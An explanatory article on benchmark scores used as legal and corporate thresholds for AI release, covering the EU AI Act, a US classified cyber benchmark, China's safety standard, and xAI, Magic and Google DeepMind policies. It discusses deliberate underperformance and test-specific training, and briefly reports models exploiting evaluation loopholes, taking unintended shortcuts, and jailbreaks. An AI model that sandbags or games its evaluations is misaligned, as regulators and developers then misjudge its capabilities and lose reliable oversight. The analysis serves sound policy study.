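# Benchmark scores as thresholds in AI release rules and compute reporting

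## What a benchmark threshold is

A benchmark threshold is a score, or a combination of scores, at which a rule changes what a developer must or may do with an AI model. The rule can be a statute, an executive order or a company's own safety policy. The pass mark in a driving test works the same way, since the licence depends on the mark even if the examiner knows more about the candidate than the mark records.

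The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a physical mark and measured elevations from it (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). In AI, it means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the tasks often stand for real-world usage. Examples of benchmarks include MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with ten possible answers each, and GPQA-diamond, which has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.

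### How a tester produces a score

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, sets out the steps for producing a benchmark score. The tester chooses the questions, writes the prompt for each one, and fixes the settings under which the model answers, such as how much reasoning it may do first. A grader then marks the answers. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a marking scheme, which a second language model often applies. Finally, a formula turns the marks into one number. Elicitation is the tester's use of prompts, tools, a token budget and attempts to bring out what a model can do, and a strong model can score low if elicitation is poor.

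The same answers can produce different scores depending on the formula. Suppose a tester puts 200 questions to a model three times each. The model answers 100 of them correctly every time, 20 twice, 30 once and 50 never. Its average over the 600 attempts is 61.7%. If a question counts as solved when at least two attempts succeed, the score is 60%. If one success is enough, it is 75%. A rule that takes effect at 70% would apply to this model under the last formula but not under the other two.

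### How a score becomes a rule

A rule therefore needs four things: a quantity, a procedure for measuring it, a cut-off (the value at which the threshold sits) and a consequence. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) supply the first three. Their quantity is a weighted sum of scores on several benchmarks. On question-and-answer tests, their procedure is to have the model reason step by step, without worked examples in the prompt, and to average three runs for most of these tests. They use the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99 on their scale, as the cut-off, but leave the actual choice to the enforcement authority. The proposal has no legal force, and the consequence would come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which places extra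 safety duties on providers of the most capable models.

A benchmark threshold is one of several kinds of threshold in AI policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates thresholds on estimated risk, model capabilities and training compute. A capability threshold may exist only in words, such as "able to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen". A benchmark threshold replaces the words with a number, and somebody then has to defend the claim that the number is equivalent to the description.

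Rules use thresholds as triggers or as release conditions. Crossing a trigger starts a duty, such as notifying an authority or running further tests. A release condition must be satisfied before a developer may deploy a model. Some false alarms are acceptable for a trigger, because further tests will show that a harmless model is harmless, and the loss is mostly time and money. Misses are worse, because a model that never sets off the trigger may never be examined more closely. A release condition is the final check, so a model that wrongly passes it can reach users.

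The two can work in sequence, with a cheap test determining which models must undergo an expensive one. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the more rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that reach a set capability level or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

### Capability tests and safety tests

That arrangement combines two kinds of test that reward opposite behaviour. A capability test measures what a model can do, and under a rule of this kind a high score triggers duties. A safety test measures how well a model avoids harm, and a high score permits release. The last row shows the results for an invented developer's new model, tested carefully and in good faith, in an invented country that has one rule of each kind.

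| | Capability test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of 200 hard problems that the model solves | Share of 400 dangerous requests that the model refuses |
| Procedure | Developer runs the test with its own prompts | Developer runs the test with its own prompts |
| Cut-off | 70% or more | 95% or more |
| Consequence | Developer must notify the regulator and fund three months of outside testing | Developer may release the model |
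| Good-faith result | 142 of 200 (71%) | 374 of 400 (93.5%) |

On the capability test, the developer would be better off with three fewer correct answers. It can lose them without changing the model, by cutting the token budget or settling for a poor prompt. On the safety test, it needs six more refusals. It could get them by making the model safer, which is the rule's purpose, or by training it on requests that closely resemble the 400 in the test. In both cases the developer is tempted to seek less oversight, so a regulator should worry that the capability score is too low and the safety score too high.

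A developer's incentive depends on which side of the cut-off the rule burdens, and the label "trigger" or "release condition" does not determine that. For example, a rule could forbid the release of any model that scores above 20% on a test of weapons-related laboratory skills. That would be a release condition based on a capability test, and the developer would again want a low score.

Developers do have a reason to score well on capability tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that companies use these same benchmarks to show customers what their models can do, so a deliberately poor result hurts their reputation. This discourages deliberate underperformance, but probably only to a limited extent. The effect is strongest when the official score is public and customers care about the benchmark, and weaker if a company can advertise a score obtained with its best prompts and file a different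 one with the regulator. No similar pressure discourages a company from inflating its score on the safety test, since a good safety score pleases both customers and the regulator.

### Why distrustful parties want a shared number

Despite these temptations, tying a legal duty to a score is appealing, most clearly where the parties have little reason to trust one another. A regulator cannot simply accept a company's account of its own model. The company wants assurance that its competitors face the same standard, and two governments negotiating limits on AI would each want to know that the other's laboratories were complying with those limits.

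A benchmark gives such parties something they can check quickly and at low cost. Developers typically run the common ones anyway. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive for their purpose if it costs more than $1,000 to run on a public interface, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. An uplift study, by contrast, needs human participants and a comparison group, because it compares how people do a task with and without an AI model's help.

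Because the tasks stay the same, a second tester can also repeat the first tester's work. Their scores will rarely match exactly because, as NAAIMES warns, a model's answers vary between runs even with the randomness setting at zero. But the testers can agree in advance on how large a difference is acceptable. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

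A common test also lets a regulator compare models from different firms. NAAIMES advises testers to mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but it does not advise them to use the same prompts for every model. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and then the second model's score understates what it can do. Holding everything constant makes the comparison simpler but may give a poor estimate of each model's limits.

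A threshold also makes decisions more final if the parties settle the test, the procedure and the cut-off before anyone knows which models will fall on which side. A company can then dispute whether the tester ran the test properly, but not how much capability is too much. The threshold limits the regulator too. If a rule begins at 70%, a model that scores 69% stays outside it even if the model alarms the regulator's staff, unless the law separately allows individual models to be designated, as the EU AI Act does.

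### The score as a proxy

These are advantages of the score itself, but the public cares about what the score represents. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one that is harder to measure. A benchmark score is a proxy for a capability, and the capability is often itself a proxy for risk, since a very capable model may do little harm if people use it carefully. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that legal definitions built on several layers of proxies are especially prone to become detached from their original purpose.

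Some of the gap exists before anyone tries to exploit it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) observes that a single score does not establish which risk the tester has measured or how robust the result is. Automatic marking also draws test designers towards tasks that a machine can easily grade, such as ten-option biology questions, even if they are worried about something harder to grade, such as patient troubleshooting in a laboratory.

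Rewarding a measure widens the gap between it and what it is meant to measure. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

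*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four ways this can happen, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The regressional kind can occur without bad faith. The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the highest scorers partly means picking the lucky ones. In the extremal kind, a relation that held in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. For example, a quiz that tracked ability in last year's models may no longer do so in much stronger ones. The causal kind arises when people raise the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Drilling a model in a test's answer format, for instance, can raise its score without improving the underlying skill. In the adversarial kind, someone who gains from the number manipulates it. This is usually the developer, but Bengio and colleagues report that models themselves now more often exploit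 loopholes in evaluations.

The usual wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if read as a law without exceptions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, particularly its tail, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. In their weak form of the law, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same set-up, with the goal written as $G = M + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure and $\xi$ the discrepancy. It examines how $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$, the average of the goal among cases that score above $m$, changes as $m$ rises. If that average climbs to the highest value the goal can take, selecting for ever higher scores still serves the goal.

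An invented example shows how it can fail. Let $G$ be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in ordinary use, and $M$ the share it refuses on a safety test. Of 100 models, 95 behave the same in both settings ($\xi = 0$), with refusal rates spread evenly from 60% to 90%. The developers of the other five trained them on the test, so they refuse 98% there but 75% in use ($\xi = -23$ points). The average model refuses 75% in use. A cut-off of 85% works fairly well: about 21 models pass, and on average they refuse about 84.5% in use. If a regulator raises the cut-off to 95% to increase safety, only the five trained on the test pass. Their average in use is 75%, the same as if the regulator had ignored the test. If those five refused only 65% in use, the stricter rule would select worse models than having no rule.

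Five dishonest results in a hundred were enough because the discrepancy was large and only a large discrepancy could reach the cut-off. Small errors on every model would have done much less damage. A capability test has the same weakness at the other end of the scale, among models that score just below the cut-off.

### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different proxy, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation; *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives the multiplication 3.5 × 7.1 as an example. The similar term FLOPS means operations per second, a measure of speed. If 10,000 chips each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, they perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in total.

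Compute measures a model's abilities less directly than a test does, but *Training Compute Thresholds* lists practical advantages: compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can't get a benchmark score until they have a model to test.

Most current laws that single out the most advanced models use compute to identify them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced such models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at $10^{26}$ operations. The EU act also calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute measure.

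## Government rules that turn on a benchmark score

By December 2026 the European Union, the United States and China all had rules under which an AI model's test results can change what its developer has to do. China's standard has public pass marks, while the American threshold is classified. The EU's law has a capability test but specifies no score, and its accompanying code of practice lets developers skip some outside testing if a new model scores no higher than an old one.

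| Rule | What the test measures | Who runs it | Cut-off | Consequence | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General capability, relative to the most advanced models | Article 51 leaves this open | No score in the article | Extra safety duties | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability relevant to one particular risk | The provider | An earlier model's scores | Exemption from some outside testing | Only companies that sign |
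| US executive order, June 2026 | Cyber capability | Federal agencies | Classified | Up to 30 days' government access before release | No |
| Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Safety of answers, and correct refusals | The provider or an outside assessor | 90% safe answers, plus two refusal rates | Supports the filing of a service with the authorities | Indirectly, through filing |

### The EU AI Act's capability test

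Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel.

The first way is an incomplete benchmark threshold, because Article 51 specifies no benchmark, testing procedure or cut-off score. The only number in the article is the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold for the compute presumption. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the act, gives a little guidance by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a score that would have put a model at the frontier in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026.

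Suppose a company trains a model with $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that matches the leading models on every common test. The compute presumption does not apply, but under the wording of Article 51 the model still has high-impact capabilities. There is no official score to check the model against, so a company that wants to avoid the extra duties can argue that its model falls slightly short of the best. The Commission would probably have to settle the matter by designating the model.

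To designate a model as having systemic risk, the Commission must consult the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the version for the period up to 1 August 2026. It lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, training compute, and the kinds of input and output, with benchmarks and evaluations fifth. The recital also mentions the number of users and the tools that the model can reach. Benchmark results are thus one piece of evidence in a designation, and a model with mediocre scores could still qualify if it had a very large number of users.

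A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must wait at least six months after the decision and give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. Because the definition is relative, one such reason could be that newer models are far more capable than the designated one. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

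Article 51(3) lets the Commission use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. Under Recital 111, the tools it chooses should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A hard mathematics test might predict general ability well but reveal little about whether a model could help with a cyber-attack. The scoring formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues is one candidate for such a tool.

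### Contesting the compute presumption with scores

Benchmark scores are of more immediate use to a provider above the compute line that thinks its model does not deserve the status. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which its website dates to 18 July 2025, explain how the classification works. A provider may contest the presumption, according to a law-firm summary on Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Another law-firm summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), adds that the provider bears the burden of rebutting it.

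Scores are the obvious evidence, since the presumption concerns high-impact capabilities and Article 51 names benchmarks as a way to evaluate them. For example, a provider might train a model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on a poor data set and find that it averages 41% on five benchmarks, while the most advanced models average 78%. The provider would have a reasonable case against the presumption if it could also show that it had tried hard to get the model's best performance. The case would be much weaker if the model averaged 74%, because better prompts or a larger token budget might close the gap.

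Orrick points out that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, when it has no finished model to test. The provider can forecast the final scores or test an unfinished version, but either may underestimate them.

The provider also wants a low score and chooses the prompts. Putting the burden of proof on the provider doesn't solve this problem, because a weak test produces the low score it needs. The Commission should repeat at least part of the testing before it accepts a rebuttal.

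If a disagreement over a provider's duties could lead to a fine, the Commission must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings and submit evidence before deciding. Procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refer to this duty.

### The Code of Practice: comparing a new model with an old one

The EU's most detailed rule on comparing scores is in a voluntary document, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The code sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties bind a provider whether or not it signs the code, and adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

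A full risk assessment is expensive, and a company that releases a cheaper version of an existing model may learn little by repeating all of it. The Code therefore allows a shortcut for each risk separately: the provider can name a "safe reference model" and try to show that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

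A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have gone through the full assessment, after which its provider judged the risks acceptable and the AI Office (the Commission's unit for such models) received the report. Second, the provider using it as a reference must know it well. Providers are presumed to know their own models, but for another provider's model they need all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. Third, the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

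The new model must then satisfy three conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and nothing else suggests such an increase.

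Suppose the reference model scored 62%, 48% and 71% on three cyber benchmarks, and the new model scores 60%, 48% and 73%. The third result blocks the shortcut unless the two-point gain falls within the "negligible" margin, or the provider can show that the gain is "minor" and does not materially increase the risk. The Code gives no figure for either term.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't have to have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release. After release, the provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must still justify using the shortcut in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

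The second condition is harsh on honest providers that run many tests. Suppose a new model has the same ability as the old one, but on each benchmark has a 20% chance of beating the old score by more than the margin through luck alone. If the benchmarks are independent, the model meets the condition on all of them with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%, when there are three, and $0.8^8$, or about 17%, when there are eight. A provider could fairly object that the rule penalises thorough testing. The rule also gives providers a reason to count few benchmarks as "relevant".

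Newcomers have a different complaint, that the shortcut mostly benefits established developers. A company with several earlier models can choose one as a reference, but a company releasing its first can't use a rival's closed model because it lacks the necessary information.

The provider runs both tests, and it gains from a low score on the new model and a high score on the old one. Samwald and colleagues try to prevent abuse with the Code's general rules on evaluation, which call for state-of-the-art elicitation and steps to minimise the risk of deliberate underperformance. They also require a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. These safeguards are sensible, but the shortcut removes the outside evaluators best placed to notice a weak test. The AI Office can ask for more samples of a model's answers, and it would need to do so fairly often for the safeguards to have much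 effect.

Small increases could also add up. If each new model is allowed to score one point above its reference and then serve as the reference for the next, the eighth successor could score eight points above the original without any outside testing. Reference models must complete the full assessment, which should prevent this, but the appendix on the shortcut doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation meets that requirement.

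Under another provision, a provider need not apply the Code's security measures to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The provision does not mention benchmarks, but a provider that relies on it will need some evidence of inferiority, and benchmark scores are the most readily available kind.

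### The American order and its classified benchmark

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns a much narrower quantity, cyber capability. It directs agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, part of the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A model with alarming abilities in biology but weak hacking skills would not meet this threshold.

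The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see its own result.

Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and they can help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The section of the order that sets up this framework cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The trigger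 has a gap, because a developer that never approaches the government may never learn that its model qualifies.

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August. The Next Web quoted a White House official as saying the framework was complete by the deadline, and reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the order does not require publication. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

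The press reported a few of those details. The framework was to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property during government access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it also contains a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper software.

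The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many models, if any, had crossed the threshold. On 3 December the administration and six companies agreed on dates for outside auditors and internal controls, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes these as part of a separate accord and lists no milestones that involve a benchmark score.

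The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration approved the launch in July.

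These events show that the government can delay a release, but they are poor evidence about the benchmark threshold. All of them began before the framework was due, and the government used export control law to compel Anthropic. The Center's claim that the episode influenced OpenAI is plausible, but it is an inference about motive. Still, a developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider what the government did to Anthropic as well as the order's terms. The benchmark may therefore matter more than its legal status suggests, because a model that crosses the threshold gives officials a reason to use their other powers.

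### China's published pass marks

China's rule measures how safely a model behaves. TC260, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, issued a first version in February 2024, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard on the same subject numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

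The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. Its force comes from a separate procedure in which providers file their services with the authorities. Under the 2024 document, providers were to carry out its safety assessment when they filed and submit the report. The 2025 standard likewise states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. A provider that wants to complete its filing therefore has good reason to meet the figures. The American translators of the 2025 text thought it unclear how far the authorities could enforce its more stringent measures, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

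The assessment uses three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test the safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

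The first bank must cover 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state and the promotion of violence, and nine concern discrimination. Each of these 17 needs at least 50 questions. The other 14, such as disclosing trade secrets or infringing someone's privacy, need at least 20 each. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. It must update all three banks at least once a month.

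In the refusal tests, a model given the minimum samples must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the first set and no more than 15 in the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. Without the second limit, a developer could pass with a useless model that refused everything.

The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 90% mark, but the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix headed "for reference". The 2024 document had put its question banks and assessment rules in the main body. On refusals, the 2025 main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others. A company could argue that a 94% refusal rate is close enough, but an official reviewing its filing could treat the appendix as the expected standard.

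To test whether a service meets the 90% mark, people check one sample of at least 1,000 answers, and software such as keyword filters and classification models checks another. Both results must reach 90%. A service with a true rate of 89% will pass one such check about one time in six. If the samples are independent and the software marks answers as a person would, it will pass both only about 3% of the time. The double check therefore protects fairly well against lucky passes, but not against questions that are too easy.

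A provider can build its own question bank and assess its own service, which creates a real risk that the questions will be too easy. The standard also suggests that developers collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model, and then test it again. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but the clause does not require the later test to use different questions. If the same questions are reused, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

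The test also leaves out some dangers that worry its drafters. The 2024 document urged providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological weapons, but the 31 risks in the 2025 standard do not specifically name any of these. A score of 98% would be good evidence that a service rarely produces prohibited content, but weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

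### Public tests and secret tests

A regulator can publish a test's cut-off while keeping its questions secret, or the reverse. China publishes the criteria and pass marks, and each provider writes its own questions. The American agencies keep both the benchmarks and the threshold classified.

Developers can predict how a published rule will apply to them. A Chinese developer can run the assessment months before it files, see that its model refuses only 91% of the questions it should refuse, and fix the problem. An American developer has to ask the government because it cannot check its own model against the federal threshold. This uncertainty matters most to small companies, which may have no contacts in the agencies and may not be able to afford an unexpected month's delay.

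A company can also challenge a published rule more easily, by showing that the tester used the wrong procedure or marked correct answers as wrong. The EU's process has this advantage only in part, because a provider can submit evidence and ask for reassessment but has no official score to dispute. Under the American order, a developer may not know the questions, the cut-off or its own result. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

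Secrecy on this scale also hides the tester's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, but they depend on government contracts, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

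A secret threshold also restrains officials less, because they could lower it to catch one company's model or raise it to spare another's without outsiders seeing the change. The Center for American Progress worries about such favouritism but gives no example of officials moving the threshold.

Secret questions and cut-offs are harder to game than public ones, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen or aim for a score just below a cut-off they do not know. Suppose a model would score 75% on a cyber test if its developer tried hard. If the public cut-off is 70%, the developer can hold the score down to 69% and stay below it. If the developer knows only that the cut-off lies between 40% and 80%, with every value equally likely, a score of 69% still has a 72.5% chance of crossing it. To reduce that chance to 10%, the developer would have to lower the score to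 44%, and so large a drop would be much harder to explain.

This protection is incomplete because a developer that wants a low score can still submit a poorly configured model, even if the developer has never seen the questions. It may also learn roughly where the threshold is by submitting several models and noting which ones qualify. The agencies will get a reliable result only if they have good access to the model and the skill to elicit its full ability.

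Another reason to keep cyber tests secret is that a realistic test may contain working attacks or unpatched weaknesses, which would help criminals if published. Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive capabilities that it would want to keep private. It concedes that a secret process inspires little confidence, and that regulators do not approve medicines or test cars this way.

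These reasons justify hiding the questions more clearly than hiding the cut-off. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points to export controls, where the government has long published technical limits, such as encryption key length, while classifying its own assessment methods. She suggests the same division for AI. Developers would know from a public screen, based on computing power or capability, whether they face a review, and classified tests would follow.

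If the government published a capability threshold, developers could try to stay below it. Training compute is harder to understate without training a smaller model, but a compute threshold would miss efficient models with strong hacking skills. The agencies would therefore still need a way to require review of models below the compute threshold.

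## Developers' own release rules that turn on a benchmark score

AI developers also publish policies that set their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, mostly stated in words. Two companies, xAI (which makes the Grok models) and Magic (a start-up that builds coding models), relied heavily on benchmark scores.

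These policies are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This requirement gives companies a reason to be vague, because officials can easily check whether a company has kept a promise that its model will score below 5%, while a promise to prevent "significant uplift" is much more open to dispute.

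### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI (2025) set two release conditions in its framework of 30 December 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's previous framework had the same limits.

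The limit on answers is easy to apply. With 400 restricted queries, a model passes if it answers 19 and fails if it answers 20. It is less clear how much protection this gives. Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, and a user tries 20 wordings of the same request. If the attempts were independent, the user would get at least one answer about 56% of the time. In practice, a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, but attackers also look for wordings that work unusually well, known as jailbreaks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the policy, points out that xAI did not specify whether its limit applied to jailbreaks.

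The MASK limit was weak, since a model could lie in 49 of 100 test cases and still pass. xAI also applied it inconsistently. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it set aside the MASK results, arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the release condition had no exception for coding models. Outsiders could at least spot this departure, because xAI had published a numerical limit with no exceptions.

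Whether a model meets a limit can depend heavily on the choice of test, as results from April 2026 show. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model wrongly complied with almost none of the harmful requests in chat, and with only 1% or 2% when the user added a jailbreak. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools, the rate was 30%. The model would therefore meet a 5% limit on chat answers but exceed the same limit sixfold on AgentHarm.

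xAI has since dropped both limits. Its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 still requires evaluations before public release, but staff now review "risk tiers", add safety margins and reach "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). The framework does not define the tiers or name a benchmark. Six months earlier, xAI had said it planned to add more numerical thresholds.

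xAI gives no reason for the change. Legal exposure is one possible explanation, and another is that the new framework follows the structure of the EU's Code of Practice, which is built on risk tiers. The Code requires those tiers to be measurable, but a company can have measurable tiers without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's tiers meet the requirement.

### Magic's coding trigger

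Magic's policy uses a score at an earlier stage. The company must start testing for dangerous capabilities if its models score high enough on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. This trigger is sensible because Magic builds coding models and would run such a benchmark anyway.

The dangers that concern Magic are much harder to measure. In the excerpts that METR reproduces, one of Magic's cyber thresholds is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. A coding score cannot show whether a model has reached that threshold, so Magic also promised to develop detailed tests for each threat before deploying frontier coding models.

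A trigger based on general coding ability soon stops distinguishing between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 87.6% on one version of LiveCodeBench, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. A company can use such a trigger to decide when to start a testing programme, but not to decide which models deserve the most attention once every new model crosses it.

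### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels of capability that it considers dangerous. It describes those dangerous levels, called critical capability levels, in words. A model reaches the one for cyber-attacks, for example, if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Crossing an alert threshold is meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment.

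The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover how much models improve between assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test, and models gain at most 15 points from one assessment to the next. The alert threshold must then be 65 or lower. If models improve twice as fast, the threshold must drop to 50, or the company must test twice as often. Google DeepMind's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows for both responses.

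The policy has become less mechanical since its first version in 2024. Google DeepMind then aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would flag a model that met a specific "pass" condition, which it called an "alert threshold" by version 2, in February 2025. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, has no fixed testing interval. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety case. It may now base an alert on expert assessments and other information as well as scores. Version 3.1 also adds "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe.

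Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges set at the level of an experienced security professional, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. The company counted a challenge as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeded. In two of the 11, the model found an unintended shortcut, but the company counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

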